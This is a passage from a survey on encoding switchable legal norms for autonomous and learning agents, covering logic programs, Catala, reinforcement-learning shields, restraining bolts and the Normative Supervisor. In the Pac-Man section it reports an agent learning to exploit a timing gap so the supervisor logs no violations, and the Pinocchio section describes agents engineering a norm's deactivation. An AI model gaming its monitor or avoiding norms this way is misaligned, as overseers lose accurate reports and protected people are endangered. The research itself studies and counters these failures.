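- A justified exception: the taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency.
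- Civil disobedience: activists openly post breastfeeding pictures that a platform bans, accept the penalty and argue that the ban should change.
- Trolling: a rich owner has a car speed everywhere to show that fines don't matter.

The proposed institution separates monitoring from judgment. It first works out which norms were in force and whether the agent broke one. If information is missing or inconsistent, it amends the case file, and if the facts change, it works out the norms again. After these steps, it examines the agent's reasons, classifies the violation and chooses a response. It fines the first taxi and waives the fine for the second. It penalizes both the activists and the trolls, but it logs only the activists' protest as a reason to review the ban and gives the trolls no say in reform.

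Slavkovik and colleagues keep the speed limit in force for the emergency taxi, record the breach and waive only the penalty, whereas an exception in defeasible logic would cancel the limit. Their approach suits exceptions that nobody could write down in advance, because the institution can judge them afterwards and the record shows how often they happen. An exception that the legislature has already written, such as the one for separate roadways, should still cancel the duty.

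The design's weak point is its test of reasons. At a minimum, a justification must be relevant, consistent with the agent's account and not contradicted by reliable evidence. A taxi that sped to save time could pass this test by claiming an emergency if nothing recorded the passenger's condition. Slavkovik and colleagues did not test the design, arguing that a toy system would teach them less than conceptual analysis. But only a trial can show whether an institution can tell a real emergency from an invented one.

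### One record, assumed to be correct

These systems can determine precisely which norms apply once the facts are established, but they mostly take those facts for granted. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly treat their institution as infallible and that real agents should be able to contest its decisions. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents report each other's violations, and the formal setup includes an "oracle" that decides whether an agent broke a norm. The paper's simplest mechanism removes any agent that another agent reports. Because the agents compete for limited rewards, an agent could benefit from a false report, and the paper also explores more robust mechanisms.

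Most designs also assume a single authority. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* assumes one global state and a set of rules whose conflicts have already been resolved. Yan and colleagues (2024) object that central control becomes impractical in very large, distributed systems, and propose that agents supervise each other instead. This removes the need for a central controller, but two supervisors may record different events, so the agents need a way to decide which record is authoritative.

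Even a central marketplace doesn't control everything its record depends on. Noriega and colleagues use the example of eBay, which has to determine which bids arrived in time but doesn't own the computers and networks that carry them. They write that full control of this kind "arguably is never met in practice". An auction house can deal with late messages by declaring its own clock final. A declaration can't settle whether a school bus's lights are on, because they go on and off regardless of what any institution has recorded. A monitor that sees only part of the road may miss the change.

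## What has been learned from turning legislation into code?

The designers of the fish market and the supply agreement wrote their rules with software in mind, whereas legislatures write for people. Their statutes spread exceptions over several sections, refer to older acts and use phrases that require judgment. Since the 1980s, programmers have translated parts of such statutes into code. They have found exceptions fairly easy to encode, while dates take more care. They mostly leave the phrases that require judgment outside the code.

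### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known early attempt to turn legislation into code. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages over two months in the summer of 1983, without help from a lawyer. She used an extended form of the logic behind Prolog, a programming language whose rules have the form "A if B and C". To show A, a Prolog program tries to show B and C. When no rule settled a condition, Sadri's program prompted the user for an answer.

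Section 1(1) of the act covers people born in the United Kingdom. In slightly simplified form, the rule is:

x acquires British citizenship on date y under section 1(1)
if x was born in the UK on date y
and y is on or after the day the act took effect
and x has a parent who qualifies on date y

A parent qualifies if they are a British citizen or settled in the country. Under a second rule, a living person who has acquired citizenship remains a citizen unless something has since ended it. The event calculus relies on the same kind of persistence, and Kowalski and Sergot, who devised it, both worked on this program.

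The first draft had no date of acquisition. Sergot and colleagues added one when they reached section 1(3), which gives some children a right to register if a parent later becomes a citizen or settles. They also had to decide when citizenship by birth begins, because the act doesn't specify it. Under the act a man was the father only of his legitimate children, but under section 47 parents could make a child legitimate by marrying after the birth. "Z is a parent of x" could therefore become true years later, so every rule that mentioned a parent needed a date.

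Exceptions were easier. Section 11(1) made certain people citizens on the day the act took effect, subject to an exception in section 11(2). The program applies section 11(1) if the person is "not prevented by 11.2", and it treats that condition as met if it fails to prove that the person is prevented. Logicians call this *negation as failure*. The program can safely use it only if anything it can't prove can be assumed false.

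That assumption gave the opposite of the intended result for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The program therefore has to grant citizenship if it fails to show that the parents did *not* qualify. Suppose a programmer treats both negatives as failure:

1. Nobody knows who the parents are, so the program fails to show that either of them qualifies.
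2. It concludes that neither qualifies.
3. The contrary now counts as shown, and the baby is not a citizen.

Sergot and colleagues fixed this by requiring positive evidence for step 2. The program prompts the user for the parents' status only after someone has identified both parents. If the parents turn up later and neither qualified, the program must withdraw its conclusion. Sergot and colleagues found no provision in the act for that case, so it is unclear whether the child stops being a citizen on the day the parents turn up or never was one.

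Some conditions concern what would have happened. For one, which covers a person who would have become a citizen "but for his having died", the programmers had to write separate sets of rules for the living and the dead. For vague conditions, they gave qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". They ran only a limited number of tests and never meant to build a finished system.

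### One piece of code per provision

Sergot and colleagues kept their rules close to the wording of the act because this makes the code easier to check and to update when the law changes. Researchers now call a close match between provisions and pieces of code *isomorphism*.

Suppose the Texas Legislature abolished the exception for separate roadways. If a programmer has encoded the duty to stop and the exception as two rules, they only need to delete the second. If they have instead written "*signal* and *stopped* and not *divided*" into the stopping, waiting and reporting rules, they need to edit all three. Missing the waiting rule would make the car stop for a bus across the median and then drive on past the children.

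Isomorphism also makes mistakes easier to find. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, eds., 2022) includes an encoding of Queensland's rule 141, which bans overtaking on the left with several exceptions. One exception applies if the other vehicle is stationary and "can be safely overtaken to the left". The printed code requires that the driver can overtake safely in a marked lane, a condition from a different exception. On a road without lane markings, the code would therefore ban overtaking that the rule allows. A reader can find the mistake in a minute because each exception has its own line of code.

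As a further check, Abidi and Libal, in the same volume, propose a method that translates the code back into legal prose, so that a lawyer who can't read logic can compare the result with the original.

Faithful code also copies the repetitions in the text. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, turned the UK Highway Code into 313 Prolog rules that a driverless car can consult. Rules 226 and 236 both require drivers to switch off fog lights when visibility improves. Merging them would have shortened the program, but Collenette and colleagues kept both to make checking easier. Their program doesn't test whether the rules conflict, and leaves the car to decide what to do.

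No arrangement of the code can confine every change to one place. Section 47 of the nationality act, for example, changed the meaning of "parent" wherever the word occurred. Once Sergot and colleagues had hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a change was easy to make.

### Catala

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language for legislation, in 2021. Programmers write each piece of Catala code directly below the paragraph of law that it implements. The language is built around the drafting habit of stating a general rule first and exceptions later. To find the value of a legal term, a Catala program works as follows:

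1. It checks the exceptions before the general rule.
2. If one exception applies, its result is the answer.
3. If two exceptions of equal rank apply and give different results, the program stops with an error.
4. If no exception applies, it checks the condition of the general rule. If that is true, the general rule gives the answer. If it is false, there is no answer, unless the programmer has set a default.

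In the bus example, the general rule sets "must stop" to true when *signal* and *stopped* are true, and an exception sets it to false when *divided* is true. An exception can have its own exceptions, so an officer's order to stop could override the exception for separate roadways.

Step 3 raises an error, whereas in defeasible deontic logic an unranked permission can cancel a duty without any message. An error is clearly better in a benefits office, where a clerk can look at the case. After an error, a car moving at 40 miles per hour would need another program to take over.

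The programming language Catala suits laws that produce an amount or a status. Merigoux and colleagues used it to encode the rules for French family benefits and discovered a bug in the official software. Catala has no built-in way to represent a duty that remains in force after someone violates it, so a programmer would have to add one for traffic law.

### How law dates its own rules

A provision has at least three kinds of date: when it comes into existence, when it takes effect, and when the facts it covers must occur. The British Nationality Act became law on October 30, 1981, but took effect on January 1, 1983. Section 1(1) covers only births on or after the day the Act took effect. Section 11(1) depends on whether a person had the right to live in the UK immediately before that day, under the Immigration Act 1971 "as then in force".

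Sergot and colleagues show the effect in a sample dialogue. A user asks whether Peter, born in May 1983, is a citizen on January 16, 1984. The answer depends on Peter's father William, so the program prompts the user for William's rights on December 31, 1982, under the immigration law in force on that date. Using the 1984 version of the law could give the wrong answer.

Rules also end in different ways. A *repeal* removes a rule from some date onward. An *annulment* removes it as if it had never existed, for instance because a court finds that a city had no power to make it. Suppose a city bans robots from working on building sites at night. On March 1, a new rule permitting licensed robots to work at night takes effect. A licensed robot works on the night of March 10, and the new rule ends on March 20.

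| Question | If the city repeals the rule | If a court annuls the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asked on March 15: was the work on March 10 permitted? | Yes | Yes |
| Asked on March 25: was the work on March 10 permitted? | Yes | No |
| Asked on March 25: is night work permitted now? | No | No |

(Courts sometimes soften the "no" in the second row to protect people who relied on the rule.)

To answer all three questions, a program needs two dates: the date of the conduct and the date from which someone is judging it. If the operator deletes the rule on March 20, the program will treat the work on March 10 as forbidden, which is wrong after a repeal. If the operator only adds an end date, the program will still treat that work as permitted, which is wrong after an annulment. Even after an annulment, an investigator needs the old version to see that the robot followed the law as it stood on March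 10. The abandoned baby raises the same problem about facts, because a later discovery can change the answer for an earlier date.

LegalRuleML, a format for exchanging legal rules that OASIS approved as a standard in 2021, keeps these dates separate from the content of the rule. A time record contains a status (such as having legal effect), a development (such as "starts" or "ends") and a point in time. Another element links the record to the encoded rule, and links can also lead back to the legal text. For the repealed city rule, one record would mark the start of its legal effect on March 1 and another the end on March 20. The format only stores this information, so a reasoning program still has to work out what it means for the robot.

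### Overtaking in Queensland

Traffic law is a harder test than nationality law because the facts change many times a second. *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (2023) encodes the state's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues split each rule into atoms by hand, marked the obligations, prohibitions and permissions, wrote if-then rules and ranked the exceptions above the general bans. Rule 140, for example, bans overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. The encoding has one rule for the ban, which always applies, and a stronger rule that permits overtaking when the atoms for a clear view and safe overtaking are both true.

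The logic was easier than turning a driving simulator's data into atoms. The simulator reported the positions, speeds and signals of all vehicles every 0.05 seconds. In one test, a car wanted to overtake a long vehicle that was turning right, and the five relevant traffic rules contained 38 atoms. At the moment that Bhuiyan and colleagues examine, the program had not established that the car had a clear view of approaching traffic, so overtaking was forbidden. Overtaking was permitted when that one atom was added.

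To decide whether a car "can be safely overtaken", the program used methods from earlier traffic research to calculate whether the distance was safe and whether the overtaking car could change lanes safely. This replaced the rule's phrase with a number of meters, and researchers, rather than the legislature or a court, chose how to calculate it.

Even the plainer phrase "on the centre of the road" needed a formula. The vehicle's lane number had to be lower than the total number of lanes, and at least as high as that total divided by the lane number and rounded down. On a three-lane road, only the middle lane meets both conditions. No lane on a two-lane road does, because lane 1 fails the second condition and lane 2 fails the first. One exception in rule 141 lets drivers pass on the left of a vehicle making a U-turn from the center of the road. With this formula, that exception could never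 apply on an ordinary two-lane road, although this limit isn't written anywhere in the encoded rule.

To test the method, Bhuiyan and colleagues made videos of 40 overtaking maneuvers, five in each of eight scenarios. In each scenario, two maneuvers were clearly legal or illegal, and three were close to the program's calculated limits. If the program calculated a safe distance of 10 meters, for example, 1 or 20 meters was a clear case and 9 or 11 meters was borderline. Eight driver trainers and 24 ordinary drivers judged the videos, and each maneuver got ten verdicts.

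| Type of maneuver | Agreement on whether it was legal | Agreement on the reason if illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 86% |
| Borderline | 59% | 59% |

These figures combine the trainers with the ordinary drivers, so they do not show how far experts agreed with the program. Bhuiyan and colleagues consider the results promising, and argue that agreement near 50% confirms that the borderline cases were truly borderline. That is reasonable, but it means that the borderline cases give little support to the chosen thresholds. The clear cases can't support them either, because if 1 meter is illegal and 20 meters is legal, a limit of 5 or 15 meters would fit as well as 10. The experiment does support the encoding of the exceptions, since a badly ranked exception would have produced wrong answers in clear cases too.

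### Road rules in near-English

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) put more weight on readability. They encoded rules on junctions from the UK Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into Prolog. Under one of their rules, which reads almost like ordinary prose, a vehicle potentially violates entering the junction if it has a red light and "it is not the case that the vehicle is stopped". People and driverless cars could in principle work from the same text.

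In their simulation, cars and ambulances drive on three roads with two intersections. Monitors, which stand in for traffic cameras, log potential violations, and a second component checks whether the vehicle had permission. A car that runs a red light commits a punishable violation, while an ambulance that does so commits a mitigated one, which carries no penalty. The monitors don't encode the exception for ambulances, so a programmer can change it without modifying them.

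Even a readable rule must specify carefully when it applies. As written, the red-light rule also matches a car that is braking normally but has not yet reached the line. Whether the monitor reports that car depends on which stretch of road it covers, which the English sentence doesn't specify.

The Queensland group tried to calculate whether overtaking was safe, whereas Sartor and colleagues assume that the sensor readings are correct and leave vague phrases to future work. Yet one of the rules they encoded, rule 171, requires drivers at a stop sign to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". They report no accuracy figures, so their work shows that road rules can be written readably and run in a simulation, but not that a car would apply them correctly.

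### Where the words run out

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why such phrases keep causing problems. General words clearly apply to some cases, but in others it is unclear whether they apply. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this *open texture*. It arises partly because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so haven't settled what they want in the unforeseen ones. When it is unclear whether a rule applies, an official has to choose whether to apply it.

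The bus rule has such a margin too. If a bus stands at the curb with its lights flashing while the driver waits for a late child who may not come, it is debatable whether the bus has stopped to take on a student. Open texture differs from a blocked view or a faulty sensor because the answer would remain debatable even if the car had every fact about the scene.

Henry Prakken's 2017 case study of Dutch traffic law applies this concern to driverless cars. He examines exceptions, conflicts between rules, open texture, changes in the law and the need for common sense, all long-standing difficulties for legal software. Dutch law, for example, forbids road users to endanger or obstruct others, and no programmer could list every way of doing that. A user could tell the nationality program whether Peter was of good character, but nobody can make such judgments for a driverless car in the second before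 it must brake. According to Collenette and colleagues, Prakken still calls for formalized traffic rules, and for cars that drive in a "safe and anticipatory" way.

Sometimes a rule is clear but too strict for the situation. *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance* (Morignot and Nashashibi, 2012) describes a car stuck behind a truck that is unloading furniture. A solid line forbids overtaking, but most drivers would cross it after a reasonable wait if the other lane were clear. The paper's program has the car cross the line when a variable for the driver's emotion changes from "Relaxed" to "Nervous". This condition is precise, but the program still needs a way to decide how long a wait makes the driver nervous, which the paper doesn't supply.

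One reply to Prakken is that drafters can supply the missing precision. The Texas Legislature specified that a left-turn lane alone doesn't separate two roadways, so programmers didn't have to guess. But drafters often hedge their numbers. Rule 226 of the Highway Code requires headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, which "generally" means being unable to see beyond 100 meters. Collenette and colleagues encoded this condition as a single atom, *visibilitySeriouslyReduced*, and left the car to determine its value. The 100-meter figure isn't in the code, so each manufacturer can choose its own.

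Programmers can also mark the margin without trying to settle it. Westhofen and colleagues, writing in Borges and colleagues' volume, worked with a law firm on the German traffic rules for highways. They wrote each rule in two versions, one that detects certain compliance and one that detects certain violations. German drivers must "generally" keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead, and the word allows for exceptions such as convoys and traffic that is just starting to move. For cars outside a convoy, the results are:

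- A car that keeps enough distance certainly complies.
- A car that follows too closely at 20 meters per second certainly violates the rule.
- A car that follows too closely at 5 meters per second gets neither verdict, because it may be starting off in a line of traffic.

Westhofen and colleagues formalized 111 rules, 62% of them completely. The others depended on terms that the researchers could define only partly or not at all.

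The remaining cases could go to a human. Parts of the nationality act already work this way. The Home Secretary may extend a 12-month limit to six years in special circumstances, and Sergot and colleagues encoded this as a second rule that applies only if the Home Secretary decides to grant the extension. A refund program could hold a doubtful claim until a clerk has looked at it. A car approaching a school bus can't wait for a ruling, so a human can only set a default beforehand or decide afterwards whether to issue a fine.

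## How are learning and planning agents made to obey switching rules?

An agent that has worked out which norms are in force still has to act on them while pursuing a task of its own. Many agents learn how to act through *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that its designers chose to reflect progress on the task. Over many trials it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. In a popular method called Q-learning, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

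Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount γ sets how much future rewards count. Once trained, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so a delivery car rewarded only for speed would learn to drive past school buses.

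### Adding the phase to the state

Penalizing a car for passing a signalling bus gives wrong results if the penalty depends only on the current state. Suppose a car is waiting behind a bus at step 3, the bus driver waves it on at step 4, and by step 5 the driver's hand is back on the wheel. At step 5 the bus is standing with its lights flashing and the car is halted behind it, just as at step 3, but now the car may pass. Since the two states are identical, the penalty for passing is the same in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

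Researchers solve this by joining the environment to a small automaton that records the phase. For the ban on passing a school bus, two phases are enough:

| Phase | What happens | Next phase | Attached reward or ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | The activation condition becomes true | Waiting | None |
| Free | Anything else | Free | None |
| Waiting | The car stays behind the bus | Waiting | None |
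| Waiting | The car passes the bus before release | Waiting | A penalty, or a block on the action |
| Waiting | The bus moves off, its driver waves or its signal goes off | Free | None |

The agent's state is now a pair made up of the road situation and the rule's phase, such as "bus standing with lights flashing, Waiting". The phase is Waiting at step 3 and Free at step 5, so the penalty can differ between the two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning works on these pairs, and a planning program with a model of the road can search them too.

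The first row uses "becomes true" because the lights are still flashing after the wave, so "is true" would send the automaton straight back to Waiting. If the software reports only the present scene, the automaton would need a third phase, Released, which lasts until the lights go off or the bus leaves.

Programs can build such automata from formulas of linear temporal logic, but this gives the agent more states to learn. Ten norms with two phases each can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

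### Shields

A *shield* blocks actions that could break a rule. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields in 2018, and Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes a later version that works in four steps:

1. Engineers build a simplified model of the environment, including how others in it behave.
2. For each state and action, a program calculates the probability that the action will lead to a violation of a temporal formula.
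3. The shield blocks the actions for which this probability is high.
4. The agent chooses among the remaining actions. In another version, the agent chooses first and the shield replaces a bad choice.

Because the calculation looks ahead, a shield could prevent a car from passing a bus and from approaching it too fast to brake in time.

Shields have difficulty when an agent can't avoid a violation, because a temporal formula is either true or false of a run. Neufeld shows this with a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore in a forest and carries them to a market. The merchant must not enter dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it in one, it has a contrary-to-duty obligation to negotiate by handing over its goods. Every route to the market crosses one dangerous area, but the merchant can avoid the other. Neufeld worked out by hand how the merchant would behave under two possible formulas.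 It can never leave the area around its home under a formula that requires full compliance, but it may walk through both dangerous areas under one where negotiation counts as compensation.

### Restraining bolts

A *restraining bolt*, named after a device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*, changes the agent's rewards but leaves all its actions available. In the original 2019 version by De Giacomo and colleagues, the agent received extra reward whenever its run satisfied a temporal formula.

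Rewarding compliance has a side effect when a norm is conditional. A car that earned points for every correct stop behind a bus could collect more by staying on the road to meet more buses. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore reversed the scheme. Their formulas describe violations, and the agent loses points when one becomes true. For the bus rule the formula would be

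F(begin ∧ (¬released U pass))

A violation occurs when the duty begins and the car then passes the bus before the duty is released. This part of an agent's score can't exceed zero, so the agent gains nothing from meeting more buses. After each violation, the automaton returns to an earlier phase so that it can detect the next one.

The designers still had to find the right penalties by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) automated this step in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps a separate score for each goal.) The designer ranks the norms, and a program calculates the smallest penalties that make the agent minimize violations of the first norm, then of the second, and so on. They proved that an agent respects the ranking if it learns the best policy under these penalties.

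They tested three cases on the merchant:

- Conflict: the merchant must reach the market before sundown and, with lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. With only the second norm, it circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market in time and avoided the second area, although that route offered more resources.
- Contrary-to-duty obligation: the merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second.
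- Change of norms: the merchant must not cut wood, but from step 15 it may do so if it is carrying none. It left the first tree alone, cut the second and then obeyed the ban again.

In the first case, the program set the penalty at 15.5 for missing sundown and 57.5 for entering danger. The sundown norm ranks higher but has the smaller penalty, so a penalty's size does not indicate a norm's rank. A penalty has to outweigh whatever else the agent would gain from the violation, and the merchant already had other reasons to go to the market.

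The third case comes closest to a rule that switches on and off. The agent has a separate Q-function for each norm, and chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + r₁f₁(t)Q₁(s, a) + r₂f₂(t)Q₂(s, a)

The first term is for the task. Each rᵢ is the penalty for one norm, and fᵢ(t) is 1 while that norm is in force and 0 otherwise. Suspending a norm therefore doesn't require retraining the agent, though the program may have to recalculate some penalties. In the experiment, fᵢ(t) depended only on a step counter, whereas a car would have to set it from what its cameras detect.

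The calculation is slow. The first case took about two and a half hours on one processor core, with a map of at most a few dozen cells. The method also stores every Q-value in a table, which is impractical for an environment as varied as a public road.

### The Normative Supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced the Normative Supervisor in 2021. It consults a program that reasons in defeasible deontic logic, so exceptions and superiority relations work as they do on paper. For a car behind a school bus, one cycle would run as follows:

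1. A translator turns the car's data into facts, such as *signal* and *stopped*.
2. A second translator adds the norms as rules, including constitutive rules such as "accelerating counts as passing when the bus is directly ahead". As *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) explains, it also adds constraints that rule out two actions at once.
3. SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible logic, derives the conclusions.
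4. The supervisor removes every action that would violate a norm, and the car takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.
5. If no action remains, the supervisor offers those that violate the fewest norms.

Neufeld built two versions of the reasoning step. The faster one usually runs the prover once and removes any action the rules forbid. It can't handle some duties that an agent can meet in several ways. Suppose that braking and pulling over both count as stopping. To enforce a duty to stop, the program would have to make both actions obligatory, and since the car can do only one at a time, each would also be forbidden. The slower version treats each action in turn as a hypothetical fact and checks whether any duty would remain unmet.

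The supervisor does not record the phase. Neufeld mostly leaves time out of the norms, so another component, such as the automaton described above, would have to supply "Waiting" as a fact.

Designers can use the supervisor in two modes. In *online compliance checking*, it filters the actions of an agent that has already finished training, as in the five steps above. In *norm-guided reinforcement learning*, it acts during training. Besides its task reward, the agent gets a reward of −1 whenever the prover finds a violation, and it learns one Q-function for the norms and another for the task. It then either adds the two with suitable weights or gives the norms priority. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are maximally compliant.

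### Pac-Man under a ban

Neufeld tested both modes on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player wins by eating all the food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and eating one earns 200 points. Neufeld forbade Pac-Man to eat ghosts, which constrains its behavior only while the ghosts are scared.

In a 20-by-11-cell maze with two ghosts, a trained agent without the supervisor ate 1.74 ghosts per game. With online checking, it ate 0.043 and still won about 91% of games. Each remaining violation that Neufeld examined was unavoidable. Neufeld also proved that Pac-Man has no lawful move in this maze in only two situations, when it is caught between two scared ghosts or when it is in a dead end with a scared ghost beside it.

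In a maze of only 5 by 3 cells with one ghost, the two modes gave very different results over 1,000 games each:

| Method | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Online checking only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

With online checking alone, the agent had learned to play by eating the ghost, and the supervisor then removed that move at the last moment. Norm-guided training let the agent plan around the ban, but the agent still broke it in about one game in seven. Combining the two methods clearly worked best.

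The single ghost eaten in the last row shows that the supervisor can fail when a ghost becomes scared during a move. The game makes a ghost scared immediately after Pac-Man moves onto a power pellet, before determining who eats whom. If Pac-Man and the ghost enter the pellet's cell together, Pac-Man eats a ghost that was not scared when the supervisor checked the move.

In another experiment, the agent learned to exploit this by causing the collision on purpose. Neufeld had the supervisor block forbidden moves throughout training, but the game still rewarded eating ghosts. The trained agent ate 0.138 ghosts per game while the supervisor was running, and the supervisor logged no violations. Neufeld prevented this by also forbidding the cell with the power pellet, after which the supervised agent ate no ghosts and won 81.2% of games. A car trained in a simulator could learn something similar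 if the simulator updated the bus's lights only after the car had moved.

### When every action breaks a norm

The merchant's forest shows how the modes differ when full compliance is impossible. With online checking, the merchant entered the unavoidable dangerous area, handed over its goods when attacked, and went around the second area. Neither temporal formula could produce this behavior. With norm-guided training alone, the merchant took the same route but fought the bandits. Fighting and handing over its goods both counted as violations with a one-point penalty, because the merchant was in a forbidden area either way, but fighting let it keep the goods.

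Neufeld's remedy is to count how many norms each action violates and use the count to choose between otherwise equally compliant actions. However, this makes a duty's weight depend on how many rules state it. In one Pac-Man experiment, Neufeld added a second rule against eating the blue ghost so that Pac-Man would prefer the orange one if it had to eat a ghost. Eating the blue ghost then broke two rules, and Pac-Man ate 0.034 orange ghosts per game but only 0.002 blue ones. A legislature that happened to split one duty across two sections would also double its weight, without meaning to. The count also gives passing a school bus the same weight as failing to file a report about it.

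### Blocking actions or pricing violations

Blocking gives the firmer assurance because a blocked action doesn't happen, however much reward it would bring. If the law changes, a programmer can edit the supervisor's rules, and the new rules apply at the next step. But a filter that checks one step at a time can let an agent reach a point where every option breaks a rule. In an example from Neufeld, a self-driving car follows a one-way street to a private road that it may not enter, and then has to trespass or reverse illegally. A car that had accounted for both rules when planning would have taken another route.

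Blocking can also make the task nearly impossible. When Neufeld banned Pac-Man from the power pellets in the large maze, it ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of games. A wider ban on whole regions around the pellets put some of the food out of reach, and Pac-Man won no games.

An agent that learns from penalties can plan ahead, but if designers add the penalties to the task reward, it will break a norm whenever it expects to gain more than the penalty. The penalties calculated for the merchant prevent this only for the rewards and map used in the calculation. If a delivery company doubled its bonus for punctuality, it would have to recalculate its penalties. Giving the norms strict priority over the task reward avoids this problem in principle. But when Neufeld tried this in the large maze with an approximate Q-function, Pac-Man stayed at its starting point, where it could not violate any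 norm.

The experiments support both penalizing rule violations during training and blocking them during operation. Designers of language-model agents face the same choice, and can have each action checked before the agent takes it and blocked if it breaks a rule.

### The Pinocchio pipeline

An agent can also avoid penalties by arranging for the norm not to be in force. Alcaraz (2026) calls this *norm avoidance* in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Suppose a car learns to sound its horn until the bus driver waves it on. The atom *released* is then true and the car may pass, but the rule was not meant to encourage this behavior.

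The thesis builds on norm-guided training and on earlier work in which software advisors represent different stakeholders, such as the user, the police and the manufacturer. In its pipeline, π-NoCCHIO, a learning agent plays Pinocchio and a set of advisors plays Jiminy Cricket. The advisors' arguments about whether a norm applies form a graph. For the bus rule, the argument "the bus is on a separate roadway" would defeat the duty to stop, and "only a left-turn lane divides the road" would defeat that argument and restore the duty. The advisors consider only arguments that fit the facts of the current state.

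People would normally have to write these arguments by hand, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts them from data, including the reasons that cancel a norm or reinstate it. Alcaraz compares the algorithm's accuracy with that of a standard classifier on several data sets. The agent learns to complete its task while following the advisors' norms. Alcaraz trains it in versions of a simulated taxi task and tracks its reward and norm violations.

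A separate set of tests covers ways to reduce norm avoidance. The scenarios vary in whether the agent or an outside event defeats the norm, and in whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists. Some also have a second goal that forces the agent through a state that defeats the norm. These scenarios are important because an agent may defeat a norm for a legitimate reason. For example, a car that turns onto a divided highway because its destination is there is not avoiding the bus rule, even though the turn removes its duty to stop.

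### Everything depends on the labels

The main objection to shields, restraining bolts and the Normative Supervisor is that all three need a list of which atoms are true. In the formal definitions, a *labelling function* supplies this list for every state, and the proofs of compliance take it as given. Pac-Man's software provides the exact position of every ghost, but physical machines, such as the robot arm on which researchers tried defeasible deontic logic in 2026, must work out the labels from sensors.

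The learner needs the same information as the supervisor, even when the supervisor's labels are correct. In one experiment, Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The agent's approximate Q-function counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their color. After norm-guided training, the agent ate only 0.018 blue ghosts per game despite the permission. When Neufeld gave it separate inputs for the two colors, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

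The automaton solves the problem of memory, but it can also prolong a labelling error. Suppose the car's software mistakes a bus driver adjusting a sun visor for one waving. The automaton moves from Waiting to Free. In the next frame the software correctly detects that nobody is waving, but the automaton stays in Free because the lights have been flashing all along and the activation condition has not newly become true. A shield would then let the car pass the children, a restraining bolt would impose no penalty, and the supervisor would report no violation if it took its phase from this automaton.

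## Do language-model agents follow rules that switch on and off?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text and chooses what to do next. It often acts by calling a *tool*, a function such as "cancel reservation" that changes something outside the conversation. Designers usually write the agent's norms as ordinary sentences in the *prompt*, the text the model reads before it replies. An airline's prompt might allow refunds on certain tickets only before departure. If the flight leaves at 10:00, that sentence is the same at 10:05 as it was at 9:55, so the model itself has to infer that the permission has ended.

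In the Normative Supervisor, separate components supply the facts, derive the duties and remove forbidden actions. In the usual language-model agent, the model does all of this while writing its next reply. When such an agent pays a refund too late, observers can't easily tell whether it misread the rule or understood it and broke it anyway. Researchers have therefore tested reasoning about rules separately from acting on them.

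### Working out what a rule requires

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each task gives the model the relevant rules and the facts of a case. In one tax task, for example, the model must decide whether they imply that Alice's total exemption for 2015 is $4,000. The model either answers directly or translates the rules and facts into a Prolog program, which a separate program runs. Some of the Prolog prompts include worked examples.

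Dou and colleagues ran eight general-purpose models on a small set of hard cases from each area: GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. The best scores were:

| Hard cases | Best direct answer | Best result with Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 44.4 (o3) |
| Baggage fees | 37.8 (o3) | 90.8 (o3) |
| Tax, yes or no | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) |
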